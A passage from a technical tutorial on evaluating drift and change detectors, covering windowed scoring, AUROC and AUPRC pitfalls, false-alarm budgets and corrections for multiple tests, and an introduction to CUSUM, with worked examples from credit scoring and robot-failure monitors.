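| Recall | 2/3 = 0.67 | 3/3 = 1 |
| Episode recall | 1/2 = 0.50 | 2/2 = 1 |
| F1 | 0.44 | 0.67 |

M₁ is easier to interpret if TDR and the delay term are multiplied first. Their product is the average credit per drift. A drift's credit is 1 if the alarm is immediate, falls in proportion to the delay, and is 0 if the alarm comes at the deadline or not at all. With the 500-record window, the two drifts have credits of 0.8 and 0, which average 0.4. One in five non-repeated alarms is true, so M₁ is 0.4 × 0.2 = 0.08.

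This makes M₁ hard to game. Haug and colleagues point out that a detector can score perfectly on any single measure by raising an alarm at every step or by never raising one. A detector that raised an alarm at every step would have an M₁ close to zero because nearly all its alarms would be false, and one that never raised an alarm would have an M₁ of exactly zero.

But M₁ also depends on how many records without drift the test stream contains. Suppose the evaluator adds 90,000 such records and the detector keeps raising four false alarms per 10,000 records. There are then 40 false alarms and one true detection, so M₁ with the 500-record window falls from 0.08 to 0.4 × 1/41, or about 0.01, even though the detector is no worse. M₁ is a fair way to compare detectors on the same stream, but comparing its values across streams is risky unless drifts are about equally frequent in each.

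### Fixing the rules in advance

Which detector scores higher can depend on the window. Suppose a second detector raises alarms only at 3,200, 5,000 and 9,000. With the 500-record window, its M₁ is 0.5 × 1/3 × 0.6 = 0.10, higher than the first detector's 0.08. With the 700-record window, its M₁ is 0.12, lower than the first detector's 0.19. An evaluator who had already seen the alarms could therefore choose a window to favor either detector. A wider window also makes random alarms more likely to count as hits.

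She should therefore choose the window before she runs the detectors, preferably based on how long an alarm stays useful. If a bank scores 100 applicants a day and an alarm is useless after a week, the window should be 700 records. Windows in published benchmarks tend to be based on other things. Cerqueira and colleagues base δ_max on the length of the dataset, from 500 records for the shortest to 2,500 for the longest.

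Iovine and colleagues base the window on the classifier whose errors the detectors monitor. The classifier keeps class counts for the latest W records, and they set max_delay to W because replacing all the old data after an abrupt drift takes W records. They then test several values of W and treat the variation in M₁ as a measure of how sensitive each detector is to the classifier. But the deadline changes with W, so some of that variation may come from the scoring rule, as in the example, where identical alarms scored 0.08 and 0.19.

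The evaluator should also make the other choices before anyone sees the results. She should state how she dates the onset, whether an alarm may precede it, and whether the deadline for a gradual drift runs from its start or its end. She should also decide how to treat repeated alarms and overlapping windows, and what to report when a detector finds no drifts or has too few false alarms to calculate an MTFA. If she publishes the position of every drift and alarm, others can recalculate the scores with a deadline that suits their use.

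## What does AUROC show, and what does it leave out?

The measures in the previous section all count alarms, so they need a threshold. AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic (ROC) curve, needs only the detector's scores.

### From scores to a curve

Suppose a bank computes the PSI for seven daily windows. The four unchanged windows score 0.02, 0.04, 0.05 and 0.11, and the three changed windows score 0.05, 0.09 and 0.30. For each possible threshold, the evaluator calculates the false-positive rate, which is the share of unchanged windows that would raise an alarm, and the detection rate, which is the share of changed windows that would raise one.

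| Alarm if the PSI is at least | False-positive rate | Detection rate |
|---|---|---|
| 0.30 | 0/4 | 1/3 |
| 0.11 | 1/4 | 1/3 |
| 0.09 | 1/4 | 2/3 |
| 0.05 | 2/4 | 3/3 |
| 0.04 | 3/4 | 3/3 |
| 0.02 | 4/4 | 3/3 |

The area under the ROC curve, which plots the detection rate against the false-positive rate, is 0.79. Counting pairs, as in the earlier definition of AUROC, gives the same answer. The three changed and four unchanged windows form 3 × 4 = 12 pairs. The changed window at 0.30 ranks above all four unchanged windows, the one at 0.09 ranks above three, and the one at 0.05 ranks above two and ties with one. AUROC is therefore (4 + 3 + 2.5)/12 = 0.79.

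A score that carries no information about the change has an AUROC of 0.5, and a perfect one has an AUROC of 1. Values below 0.5 mean that changed windows tend to score lower than unchanged ones. In *RankShift*, a single-author preprint, Ahmed (2026) tests a detector on system logs that compares the share of each message type in a window with its share in the reference data, much as PSI does. He made changed windows by moving messages from one type to another without changing the total number. A monitor of the total had an AUROC of exactly 0.5. RankShift's AUROC was 0.787 when he moved messages to rare types, but 0.398 when he moved them to common types, because those changed windows tended to look more normal to the detector than the originals.

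AUROC depends only on the order of the scores, so it is useful for comparing candidate scores on the same test windows before anyone chooses a threshold. A PSI of 0.25 and an MMD of 0.25 aren't directly comparable, but the AUROCs of the two scores are on the same scale.

A new threshold cannot fix a poor ranking. In *Streaming Failure Forecasting*, Jadhav, Beriwala and colleagues (2026) studied monitors that predict whether a robot will fail at its task. On recorded runs of four robot-control models, the average AUROC of a fixed monitor fell from 0.62 to 0.54 after a switch to a new task or a new version of the model. Chance is 0.5, so a monitor with an AUROC of 0.54 will do badly at almost any threshold.

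### What counts as one case

Suppose the daily PSI is 0.02, 0.03, 0.03, 0.04 and 0.20 in an unchanged working week, and 0.08, 0.09, 0.10, 0.12 and 0.15 in a changed one. If each day is a case, every changed day scores higher than four of the five unchanged days, so AUROC is 20/25 = 0.80. If each week is a case and its score is the highest daily PSI, the changed week scores lower (0.15 versus 0.20) and AUROC is 0. If the score is the weekly average instead, the changed week scores higher (0.108 versus 0.064) and AUROC is 1.

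Two weeks are far too few for a real test, but the choice of unit matters with any amount of data. The evaluator should score the unit that the operator will act on. If the bank reviews its scorecard once a week, that unit is the week.

Window length matters just as much. Suppose an attribute has a mean of 0 and a variance of 1 in the reference data, and a change raises its mean by δ. The detector's score is the mean of the n values in a window. If the values are independent and normally distributed, an unchanged window's score has mean 0 and variance 1/n, and a changed window's score has mean δ and variance 1/n. The difference between the two scores has mean δ and variance 2/n. AUROC is the probability that this difference is positive:

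AUROC = Φ(δ / √(2/n)) = Φ(δ√n / √2)

Here Φ is the standard normal cumulative distribution function. The table gives the results for δ = 0.2, together with the detection rate at a threshold that 1% of unchanged windows exceed.

| Values per window | AUROC | Detection rate at 1% false positives |
|---|---|---|
| 25 | 0.76 | 9% |
| 100 | 0.92 | 37% |
| 400 | 0.998 | 95% |

The detector and the change are the same in every row. An AUROC of 0.92 therefore applies to a particular combination of detector, window length and size of shift, and it means little if the evaluator reports only the detector.

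Real detectors behave similarly. In *Window-Based Distribution Shift Detection for Deep Neural Networks*, Bar-Shalom, Geifman and El-Yaniv (2022) altered the images given to an image classifier and ran KS tests on its output probabilities. When the classifier was ResNet50, the tests' AUROC across all shifts rose from 0.61 with windows of 10 images to 0.89 with 100 and 1.00 with 1,000. With 100 images, AUROC was 0.71 for slightly zoomed-out pictures and 1.00 for a set of photographs chosen to fool classifiers. The zoom lowered the classifier's accuracy by only 1.8 percentage points, so an operator who wants to catch only harmful shifts might not mind missing it.

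In the formula above, AUROC depends on n and δ only through nδ², so a shift half as large needs four times as much data to reach the same AUROC. *ACTUS How Uncertain Is My Action?* (Li, Yang and colleagues, 2026) derives a similar rule for a detector that checks whether a robot carries out its commands correctly, but divides nδ² by a correction for errors that are not independent. Over 254 shifts, the measured AUROC was always within 0.05 of the predicted value.

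Li and colleagues also show that more data may not help if all the data from one session share an error. The bank could have the same problem. Suppose each day's applicants share a random offset with a standard deviation of 0.2, perhaps because of paydays or the weather, and each window covers one day. The variance of a window's mean is then 1/n + 0.04. With δ = 0.2, AUROC cannot exceed Φ(0.2/√0.08), or 0.76, however many people apply that day. Windows that cover many days would average out the offsets, but the detector would respond more slowly.

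### Few false positives, few detections

Most operators can use only the far left of the ROC curve. If the bank scores one window a day, a false-positive rate of 20% means a false alarm every five days on average.

AUROC guarantees surprisingly little there. Suppose the detection rate is t at a false-positive rate of f. The curve never falls, so it is no higher than t to the left of f, and it cannot exceed 1 to the right. AUROC is therefore at most ft + (1 − f), which rearranges to

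t ≥ 1 − (1 − AUROC)/f

An AUROC of 0.983 guarantees a detection rate of at least 1 − 0.017/0.05 = 66% at 5% false positives. At 1% false positives, the formula gives a negative number for any AUROC below 0.99, so an AUROC in that range doesn't guarantee any detections. Most detectors do better than this worst case, but the detection rate can be far below the AUROC even when nothing is odd about the scores. In the normal example, an AUROC of 0.92 came with a detection rate of 37% at 1% false positives.

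Ahmed reports a much larger gap on Thunderbird, a supercomputer log that he divided into one-minute windows. He counted a window as anomalous if it contained at least one message labelled as an anomaly. RankShift had an AUROC of 0.983 but detected only 21.3% of the anomalous windows at an alert threshold meant to limit false positives to 5%. Ahmed attributes the gap to measuring the detection rate at one strict threshold, since AUROC covers all thresholds.

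That is true in general, but it cannot be the whole explanation here. The actual false-positive rate was 4.6%, and at that rate an AUROC of 0.983 guarantees a detection rate of at least 63%. Conversely, given the detection rates that Ahmed reports at three alert levels, the AUROC can be at most about 0.94.

The two figures come from different set-ups. Ahmed measured AUROC using reference data from the first half of the log and tested on the whole second half. He measured the detection rate using reference, calibration and test windows all from the second half. The study therefore doesn't show what RankShift would have detected at the 5% level in the first set-up. The choice of reference data can matter a great deal. On another supercomputer log, BGL, RankShift's AUROC was 0.923 when Ahmed split the windows at random but 0.699 when the reference data came from the first half of the log and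 the test data from the second.

*RankShift* is thus weak evidence for the size of the gap. *From Probe Scores to Alarm Policies* (2026) provides a milder example, evaluating monitors that use the internal activations of language-model agents. On 762 held-out requests, a monitor that combined activations with observable signals had an AUROC of 0.943. At a threshold certified for 5% false positives, it detected 71% of positive cases, short of the 80% the researchers had required in advance. The actual false-positive rate was only 2.1%, so a cautious threshold accounts for some of the shortfall.

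### Partial AUROC and AUPRC

The detector with the higher AUROC can be the worse one at the threshold an operator would use. Suppose detector A gives 60% of changed windows a higher score than any unchanged window, but cannot tell the other 40% from unchanged windows. Its AUROC is 0.6 + 0.4 × 0.5 = 0.80. Detector B scores every changed window above 90% of the unchanged ones but below the other 10%, which are December windows with high scores caused by holiday spending. Its AUROC is 0.90. At a false-positive rate of 5%, detector A finds 62% of the changes and detector B finds none.

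Partial AUROC is the area under the ROC curve up to a chosen false-positive rate. Dividing it by that rate gives the average detection rate over the range. Up to a 5% false-positive rate, this average is 0.61 for detector A, 0 for detector B and 0.025 for a score that ranks at random. Some software rescales partial AUROC so that a random ranking gets 0.5, so an evaluator should say which version she reports. She also needs many unchanged windows, because with only 100, the result up to a 5% false-positive rate depends on the five unchanged windows with the highest scores.

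The area under the precision-recall curve (AUPRC) is meant for rare positives. It plots precision against recall, which here is the detection rate. One common way to compute it is to go down the ranking and average the precision at each changed window. In the example with seven windows, the changed window at 0.30 comes first, so precision there is 1/1. Precision is 2/3 at 0.09, because the unchanged window at 0.11 ranks higher, and 3/5 at 0.05. The average is 0.76.

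If there were ten times as many unchanged windows with the same mix of scores, the three precisions would become 1/1, 2/12 and 3/23, and AUPRC would fall to 0.43. AUROC would still be 0.79, because each changed window would still score higher than the same share of unchanged ones.

The chance level of AUPRC also changes with the prevalence, the share of cases that are positive. A score with no information has an AUPRC about equal to the prevalence, which is 3/7 (0.43) in the small set and 3/43 (0.07) in the large one. An AUPRC of 0.43 would therefore be no better than chance in the small set but about six times the chance level in the large one, so an AUPRC is hard to interpret without the prevalence.

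In drift tests, the prevalence of positive windows can be fairly arbitrary. If the data change on day 10 and never change back, every later window is positive. About half of the windows are then positive if the test ends on day 20, and about 90% if it ends on day 100. An evaluator who wants AUPRC to reflect live use has to decide how long a drift would last before somebody dealt with it.

### A robot monitor with an AUROC of 0.972

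Mahato and Ren (2026), in *Early Warning Signals for OpenVLA Failure under Visual Distribution Shift*, show how much these measures can differ for one monitor. OpenVLA is a model that turns camera images and written instructions into robot actions. They ran it on five simulated tasks, with 20 episodes per task in each condition. It succeeded in 57 of 100 ordinary ("clean") episodes and in 17 of 100 episodes with a black rectangle over part of the image.

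The paper's best monitor applies logistic regression to activations from one of the model's layers. At every step, it scores how likely a failure is to follow soon. The 15 steps before a logged failure count as positive. Within the failed episodes with the black rectangle, AUROC was 0.972 and AUPRC was 0.352.

Mahato and Ren do not report the share of positive steps. In some of their other runs, monitors with an AUROC of about 0.55 had an AUPRC of about 0.035, so the AUPRC expected by chance was probably around 0.03. An AUPRC of 0.352 would then be roughly ten times the chance level, but over much of the curve, most flagged steps would still be false positives.

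They then set a threshold that 5% of the steps in clean episodes exceeded. A warning began after two such steps in a row and lasted three steps, and another could not begin for five more. The monitor still gave an average of 3.32 warnings per clean episode. Warnings covered 2.63% of the steps, so an average episode had about 3.32 × 3/0.0263 ≈ 380 steps. At 5% per step, about 19 steps in each episode exceeded the threshold, which is a lot for a robot that should run uninterrupted.

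The warning count has two weaknesses. The threshold was set on the same episodes in which the warnings were counted, and a later section covers the effects of doing this. Also, OpenVLA often fails even in clean episodes, so some of the warnings may have been right.

A more serious weakness of the AUROC is that the training and test episodes, though from separate runs, shared their tasks, starting positions and random seed, so the monitor may partly have recognised familiar scenes. When the researchers shifted the camera image instead of covering it, without retraining the monitor, AUROC fell to 0.689. Those episodes also had the same starting positions as the training data. Neither figure measures how well the monitor would do in new episodes, and Mahato and Ren describe their results as retrospective separability, not prediction.

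The camera test also shows how much AUROC depends on the choice of negatives. Mahato and Ren compared the logistic monitor with a simpler one based on the difference between average activations in failed and successful episodes.

| Negative steps come from | Logistic monitor | Simpler monitor |
|---|---|---|
| Failed episodes only | 0.689 | 0.635 |
| Failed and successful episodes | 0.725 | 0.731 |

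If AUROC is computed only on failed episodes, a monitor has to identify the moment just before the failure. If successful episodes are included, it can also raise its AUROC by separating episodes that will fail from those that will succeed, even at early steps. The logistic monitor does better on failed episodes alone, but the simpler monitor is slightly ahead when successful episodes are included.

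### Scores that only measure time

A failing robot often keeps trying until the time limit, while a successful one stops early. A monitor that outputs only the elapsed time can therefore look excellent. Jadhav and colleagues score each episode by the monitor's highest output during it, and on one set of simulated tasks, elapsed time alone flagged every failure with a false-positive rate of 10.1%. Such a monitor would be useless in practice because it identifies a failure only after most successful episodes have ended.

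They prevent this by counting scores only up to the length of the shortest recorded episode of the same task. Every episode then has the same highest elapsed time, so all pairs tie and AUROC falls to exactly 0.500. However, this also excludes signs of failure that a monitor detects later, even if there would still be time to act on them.

Jadhav and colleagues also compare failures only with successes at the same task. Suppose a robot fails 80% of the time at a hard task and 20% of the time at an easy one, with equally many episodes of each. If the evaluator pooled all the episodes, a score that only identifies the task would have an AUROC of 0.8 × 0.8 + 0.5 × (0.8 × 0.2 + 0.2 × 0.8) = 0.80. Within each task, the same score would have an AUROC of 0.5.

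Drift tests can have the same leak. If a stream changes once and never changes back, all the changed windows come after all the unchanged ones, so the number of days since the start has an AUROC of 1, as does a meter reading that only increases. An evaluator can check for this by running the detector on a second stream of the same length with no drift and comparing windows from the same days. If the later windows score higher in that stream too, part of the AUROC comes from the passage of time.

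AUROC also doesn't measure how quickly a detector responds to a change. Suppose one detector's scores rise steadily over ten changed days, and another gives the same ten scores in reverse order. Their AUROCs are identical, but the detector with falling scores would raise its alarm on the first day, while the other might take more than a week. Curves that include detection delay, covered in a later section, can distinguish them.

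### Intervals and missing classes

An AUROC from a small test is uncertain, and it is easy to overestimate a test's size. The 83 failed episodes with the black rectangle contain up to 83 × 16 = 1,328 positive steps, counting the step of the failure itself. But neighbouring steps have nearly the same images and activations, so there are far fewer independent cases. If the 16 steps in each episode were identical, a confidence interval that treated them as independent would be four times too narrow.

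The usual remedy is to bootstrap whole episodes. The evaluator draws episodes at random with replacement until she has as many as in the original test, keeps all the steps of each drawn episode together, and recomputes AUROC. After a few thousand repetitions, the middle 95% of the results form an approximate 95% interval. Mahato and Ren give no intervals but recommend this method for later studies. They add that grouping steps by episode cannot help if the test repeats the training episodes.

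The choice of what to resample when computing a confidence interval can change the conclusion. Jadhav and colleagues built several test streams from the same pool of recorded episodes. On their main test, a monitor that kept learning had an AUROC 0.030 higher than the fixed monitor. The 95% interval for this difference was −0.0004 to 0.063 when they resampled episodes, which includes zero, and 0.004 to 0.059 when they resampled streams, which does not. The interval based on episodes is easier to defend because the streams share episodes and so are not independent.

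For a drift detector, the independent case may be an entire drift rather than a single window. If a stream changes once and 50 windows follow, all 50 are positive, but they show how the detector responds to only one change. Resampling those windows can't show how its response would vary across other changes, so the evaluator needs more streams or more injected drifts.

AUROC compares pairs of positive and negative steps, so it is undefined when there are no positive steps. This happened when Mahato and Ren altered the colours of the image and OpenVLA had no failures in 100 episodes. AUPRC was also undefined. Similarly, a task at which the robot always succeeds or always fails adds no pairs to Jadhav and colleagues' within-task measure.

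An evaluator should report such cases rather than silently omit them from an average. The episodes with altered colours are a good test of whether a monitor raises alarms over a visible but harmless change, and an evaluator can count those alarms even when there are no failures.

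## How should false alarms be counted and budgeted?

The number of false alarms depends on how often a detector runs, which AUROC does not take into account. Suppose a test flags 1% of normal windows. If the bank runs it once a day, it gets about four false alarms a year. If the bank runs it every hour, it gets about 88 (8,760 × 0.01).

### Four meanings of "false-alarm rate"

Researchers use the term "false-alarm rate" for different quantities. In *Statistical process control via p-values*, Nguyen and Wang (2026) use it for the probability that a single test gives a false alarm. Others use it for the share of normal windows that get an alarm, which is the false-positive rate on an ROC curve. That share is larger than the single-test probability if the detector runs several tests on each window. In the two benchmarks described earlier, Cerqueira and colleagues count false alarms per unit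 of time, while Iovine and colleagues calculate the share of alarms that are false.

The table gives all four for two detectors. One runs a single test every hour at the 1% level. The other tests 14 independent attributes once a day at the 5% level each, and flags the day if any test gives an alarm. Two real shifts occur each year, and each detector finds 90% of them, or 1.8 a year on average.

| | One test an hour at 1% | 14 tests a day at 5% |
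|---|---|---|
| Probability of a false alarm per test | 1% | 5% |
| Share of normal windows flagged | 1% | 1 − 0.95¹⁴ = 51% |
| False alarms per year | 8,760 × 0.01 = 88 | 365 × 0.51 = 187 |
| Share of alarms that are false | 88/(88 + 1.8) = 98% | 187/(187 + 1.8) = 99% |

The hourly detector therefore has a false-alarm rate of 0.01 or 0.98, depending on which definition the evaluator uses. Only about 2% of its alarms are real, because it runs thousands of checks a year and only two real shifts occur. Detecting every shift instead of 90% of them would raise that share only to 2/(2 + 88), or 2.2%. When real shifts are this rare, alarms can be made trustworthy only by greatly reducing the number of false ones.

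### The wait for the first false alarm

Quality engineers call a process "in control" while nothing has changed. The in-control average run length, ARL0, is the mean time to the first false alarm. Kenett and Pollak note in *On assessing the performance of sequential procedures for detecting a change* that the field has judged detectors mostly by average run lengths. *E-detectors* (2022) defines the false alarm rate as 1/ARL0.

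If the tests are independent and each has probability α of giving a false alarm, the chance of getting through T tests without one is (1 − α)^T. This gives

P(at least one false alarm in T tests) = 1 − (1 − α)^T

ARL0 = 1/α

For the hourly detector, ARL0 is 100 hours. The probability of at least one false alarm is 21% after a day, 82% after a week and 99.9% after 30 days.

As T grows, this probability tends to one for any fixed α, however small, because (1 − α)^T tends to zero. It also tends to one for dependent tests if ARL0 is finite, because any chance of never raising a false alarm would make the mean wait infinite. An operator who wants to limit the probability of even one false alarm must therefore specify a time period or use one of the anytime-valid tests covered in a later section.

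ARL0 is the mean wait for a first false alarm, and it is easily mistaken for a period free of false alarms. The hourly detector has a 63% chance of a false alarm within its ARL0 of 100 hours, and half of all first false alarms come within 69 hours. *Asymptotic Exponentiality of the Distribution of First Exit Times* shows that for many standard detectors the wait is roughly exponential. For these detectors, ARL0 alone is enough to estimate the probability of a false alarm by time T, which is about 1 − exp(−T/ARL0).

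*A Method for Detecting Life-Threatening Signals in Serum Potassium Level* (2016) applies this formula to heart attack patients. At one threshold, ARL0 was about 180 measurements, which implies a 28% chance of a false alarm within 60 measurements, but 39% of the patients who survived had an alarm by then. At a stricter threshold, with an ARL0 of about 1,203, the formula gives 5%, but the actual figure was 23%. The study concludes that survivors' potassium levels also change, though less. When an operator gets more alarms than ARL0 predicts, the extra alarms could likewise come from real changes or from a wrong model of normal data.

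The mean wait for a false alarm can also hide large differences between installations. Suppose a bank compares the average of each day's applicants with the average of a fixed, equally large reference sample, using a two-sided test at 5%. Over all possible reference samples, the mean wait is at least 1/0.05 = 20 days. But if the bank's reference average happens to be exactly right, the chance of a false alarm is only 0.6% a day and the mean wait is about 180 days. If it is two standard errors off, the chance is 22% a day and the mean wait is about five days.

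### From a budget to a threshold

Suppose the bank will accept two false alarms a year. With hourly tests, each test needs a significance level of 2/8,760, or about 0.00023, and ARL0 is half a year if the tests are independent. If the detector still found 90% of the real shifts, 47% of its alarms would be real (1.8/(1.8 + 2)), up from 2%. It would probably find fewer, because a stricter threshold slows detection, as the next section explains.

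A budget that averages two false alarms a year gives an 86% chance of at least one in any year (1 − e⁻²). If the bank instead wanted at most a 5% chance of any false alarm in a year, each test would need a level of 0.05/8,760, or 0.0000057, which is 40 times stricter. *Nonparametric Change-Point Detection for Modern Data* (2026) lists both kinds of limit, a minimum ARL0 and a maximum probability of a false alarm within a chosen period, along with a maximum probability over the whole stream. *A Note on Online Change Point Detection* (2020) adds a maximum probability within any interval of a set length. The bank has to choose one of these limits before anyone can convert its budget into a threshold.

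Checking that a detector stays within its false-alarm budget takes a lot of data without drift. If false alarms are independent and average two a year, about 14% of years will have none and 5% will have five or more, so one year's count is weak evidence of the true rate. Even a detector that raises no false alarms has to run for 18 months before the evaluator can be 95% confident that its true rate is below two a year. At that rate, 18 months would produce three false alarms on average, and the chance of seeing none would be e⁻³, or about 5%.

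### Many attributes, many days

The usual way to limit false alarms when running many tests is the Bonferroni correction, which divides the acceptable probability of a false alarm by the number of tests. For 14 attributes and an acceptable false-alarm probability of 5% per day, each test uses a significance level of 0.05/14 ≈ 0.0036. The probability that at least one of several events happens is never more than the sum of their probabilities, so the chance of a false alarm on a normal day is at most 14 × (0.05/14) = 5%, even if the attributes are correlated.

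Correcting for the number of attributes but not the number of days still allows 18 false alarms a year. With 14 attributes tested daily, a budget of two a year requires a significance level of 2/(14 × 365), or 0.00039, for each test.

The tests need not get equal shares. *Bootstrap-Calibrated Spectral Divergence Tests for Online Detection of Covariance Matrix Changes* (2026) divides the budget first among window lengths and then among the windows of each length. If a bank accepts a 5% chance of a false alarm per year and splits it equally between daily and weekly windows, each daily test gets 0.025/365 = 0.00007. Each weekly test gets 0.025/53 = 0.00047, nearly seven times as much. (The method rounds the number of weeks up.)

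To use Bonferroni over time, the operator must know how many tests there will be. If the operator instead divides α by the number of tests so far, testing at α on the first day, α/2 on the second and α/3 on the third, the levels add up to more than 2α by the fourth day, and the sum grows without limit. In simulations in *Sequential Structure-Sensitive Residual Diagnostics for PDE Inverse Problems* (2026), this rule had a false-alarm rate of 8.5% against a nominal 5%.

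### *When Drift Detectors Cry Wolf*

Singh ran a 30-day test on unchanging census data, using 14 attributes, a fixed reference set, daily batches of 50 to 500 records and five random seeds. At a threshold of 0.2, PSI's results depended heavily on batch size.

| Records per day | Days with a PSI alarm, out of 30 |
|---|---|
| 50 | 30 |
| 100 | 29 |
| 150 | 12.2 |
| 200 | 1.6 |

With ten groups and a large reference sample, chance alone gives an average PSI of roughly 9/n for a batch of n records. That average is 0.18 at 50 records, just under the threshold, so any of the 14 attributes could exceed it by chance. The average falls to 0.09 at 100 records and 0.045 at 200. At 100 records, then, sampling noise in well-filled groups does not seem enough to explain 29 alarm days. Rare values may have made the PSI vary more than this formula suggests.

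Singh also tried a Bonferroni correction on the KS test, MMD and LSDD (least-squares density difference, another comparison of whole distributions). His tables don't support his claim that the correction substantially reduced false alarms but also reduced sensitivity. The false-alarm counts with and without the correction are identical for all three tests at all ten batch sizes, and his results on drifting data include no corrected tests. He also gives the corrected significance level as about 0.007, but 0.05/14 is about 0.0036.

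MMD compares all 14 attributes in a single test, so it needs no correction for multiple tests. At a 5% level, it should have raised about 75 false alarms over the 1,500 simulated days (30 days, five seeds and ten batch sizes). It raised nine, or 0.6%, which is close to the rate expected at a 0.7% level. The mistake may be that the supposedly uncorrected tests used the stricter level too. The study is useful evidence that PSI's fixed threshold fails on small batches, but it doesn't show what the Bonferroni correction does.

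### Correlated tests and overlapping windows

The expected number of false alarms is the number of tests times the false-alarm probability per test (α), whether or not the tests are independent. Correlation affects when the alarms come. Suppose a detector flags 1% of normal hours. If its false alarms come exactly 100 hours apart, starting at a random point, the mean wait for the first (ARL0) is 50.5 hours. If they come in runs of ten, the mean wait is about 1,000 hours. In both cases the operator gets about 88 flagged hours a year. Nguyen and Wang prove that the regular pattern gives the shortest possible mean wait, because ARL0 is at least (1 + 1/α)/2 however the tests depend on one another.

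When tests are correlated, the chance of at least one false alarm is hard to work out from the false-alarm rate of a single test. *Sequential Certification of Threshold Decisions in Rare-Event Risk Prediction* (2026) simulated 95% confidence intervals for the predicted risk of 40 profiles. If the intervals had been independent, at least one would have missed the true value in 1 − 0.95⁴⁰ = 87% of runs. This happened in only 18.9% of runs because the estimates were strongly correlated. With 20 checks as data came in, the figure rose to 76.2%.

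Drift detectors with sliding windows repeat tests in much the same way. Martin, Satterthwaite and Barnett (2026), in *Sequential Control of False Positives in Online Change Point Detection*, consider a detector that uses smartphone data to find changes in psychiatric patients' behaviour. Every day it looks for a change within the past seven days, so consecutive tests share most of their data. In simulations with one measurement a day, testing at the 5% significance level gave at least one false alarm in 31% of 14-day periods, compared with 51% for independent tests.

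The Bonferroni correction was stricter than necessary here. Limiting the probability of a false alarm to 20% per 14 days meant using a daily level of 0.2/14 = 1.4%, but the actual probability was only 11%. Martin and colleagues instead simulated 1,000 series without a change, recorded the smallest p-value in each 14-day period, and set the threshold so that 20% of those values fell at or below it. On new simulated data, this threshold gave a false-alarm probability of 22%. It detected 57% of one-standard-deviation shifts within 14 days, compared with 45% for Bonferroni. However, the simulated days were independent of one another, so the threshold accounts for overlap between windows but not for correlation in the data.

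A monitor can raise far too many false alarms even when each test uses a strict significance level. In the working paper *Output-Only Identification and Spectral Monitoring of Coupled Feedback Networks*, Woo (2026) simulated five feedback loops that influence one another, much as large investment funds move the prices that other funds react to. His monitor tested all 20 links between the loops in windows of 250 time steps, advancing five steps at a time. It raised an alarm if the same link exceeded a threshold of 2.576 standard errors in two consecutive windows. For a single one-sided test, that threshold has a nominal false-alarm probability of 0.5%.

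Woo ran the monitor 40 times on data with no change between the loops, and 90% of the runs produced at least one false alarm. Each run contained 20 × 151 = 3,020 tests. Requiring two consecutive windows to flag a change gave little protection, because neighbouring windows shared 245 of their 250 steps. Four separate windows instead of 151 overlapping ones would reduce the number of tests to 80, and if those were independent, the probability of at least one false alarm would be 1 − 0.995⁸⁰ = 33%. Overlap may not explain the whole difference, because the false-alarm rate of individual tests could have exceeded the nominal 0.5% in windows this short.

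Requiring three consecutive windows above a threshold of 3.72 standard errors cut the share of runs with a false alarm to 10%. But the monitor then missed 18 of 40 real changes, while at the loosest setting it missed none. These figures are rough because each setting had only 40 runs.

### Merging alarms and starting again

Overlapping windows also produce runs of alarms. One unusual day stays in a 30-day sliding window for 30 days and could set off an alarm on each of those days. If the bank merges such repeats into one incident, it should set its false-alarm budget in incidents too.

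But merging can make a very poor detector look good. The detector with 14 daily tests at 5% gives 256 single-test alarms a year on 187 different days. Suppose the bank merges alarms until seven days in a row have passed without one. The chance of seven alarm-free days in a row is 0.49⁷, or about 0.7%, so a new incident begins only about 187 × 0.0066 = 1.2 times a year. The detector meets a budget of two a year, even though it is almost always in the middle of an incident and a real shift would not start a new one. An evaluator who merges alarms should therefore also report the share of time the detector spends in an incident.

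The count also depends on what the operator does after an alarm. *On Robustness of the Shiryaev-Roberts Procedure for Quickest Change-Point Detection* (2015) explains that if the detector restarts after each alarm, ARL0 is the average time between false alarms and 1/ARL0 is their frequency. An ARL0 of six months then matches a budget of two false alarms a year. A detector that needs fresh baseline data after each alarm will raise slightly fewer, but only because it can't detect changes while collecting that data. In their study of real smartphone data, Martin and colleagues collected a new baseline for 14 days after every alarm, during which the detector could not find a change.

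If the detector does not start afresh after an alarm, the time to the first false alarm may be a poor guide to when later ones will occur. *Universality of e-detectors for ARL control* (2026) proposes limiting the expected number of false alarms to at most a fixed rate times the expected monitoring time. The limit has to hold even if the operator uses the data to decide when to stop monitoring. With a limit of two a year, a bank that monitored for three years on average could expect at most six false alarms, including any soon after a restart.

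A team should specify whether its false-alarm budget applies to one model or to everything it monitors. On the real data, Martin and colleagues accepted a 20% chance of a false alarm per patient in any seven days. At that rate, a clinic monitoring 40 stable patients would get false alarms for about eight of them every week.

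## How much detection delay does a lower false-alarm rate cost?

Raising the threshold is the simplest way to reduce false alarms, but the detector then takes longer to signal a real change. The added delay depends on the detector and the size of the change. The usual benchmark is CUSUM, which E. S. Page introduced in 1954, because under some strict assumptions no other detector offers a better trade-off.

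### CUSUM step by step

Suppose a bank computes one score an hour. In normal operation the scores are independent and normally distributed with a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1, and the bank wants to know if the mean rises to 1. For each score x, CUSUM computes the log-likelihood ratio

ℓ(x) = ln(f₁(x)/f₀(x))

where f₀ and f₁ are the probability densities before and after the change. The ratio is positive if x is more likely under the new distribution. For this shift it works out as x − 0.5. CUSUM adds up these values but never lets the sum fall below zero:

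Wₙ = max(0, Wₙ₋₁ + ℓ(xₙ)), starting from W₀ = 0

It raises an alarm when the sum reaches a threshold b. In the example below, b is 3 and the change begins at hour 5.

| Hour | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Score x | 0.3 | −0.8 | 1.1 | −0.4 | 0.9 | 1.6 | 0.2 | 1.9 | 1.3 |
| x − 0.5 | −0.2 | −1.3 | 0.6 | −0.9 | 0.4 | 1.1 | −0.3 | 1.4 | 0.8 |
| Sum W | 0 | 0 | 0.6 | 0 | 0.4 | 1.5 | 1.2 | 2.6 | 3.4 |

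Before the change, each score lowers the sum by 0.5 on average, so the sum keeps returning to zero. After the change, each score raises the sum by 0.5 on average. The alarm comes at hour 9, four hours after the change.

A test that checks each hour on its own, with a 1% false-alarm probability, would have raised no alarm, because none of these scores exceeds 2.33. Such a test is a form of Shewhart chart, which loses information by ignoring past observations (Xie, Zou and colleagues, 2021, *Sequential (Quickest) Change Detection*). But for a given false-alarm rate, it has the highest probability of detecting a change at the moment it happens.

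### Lorden's bound

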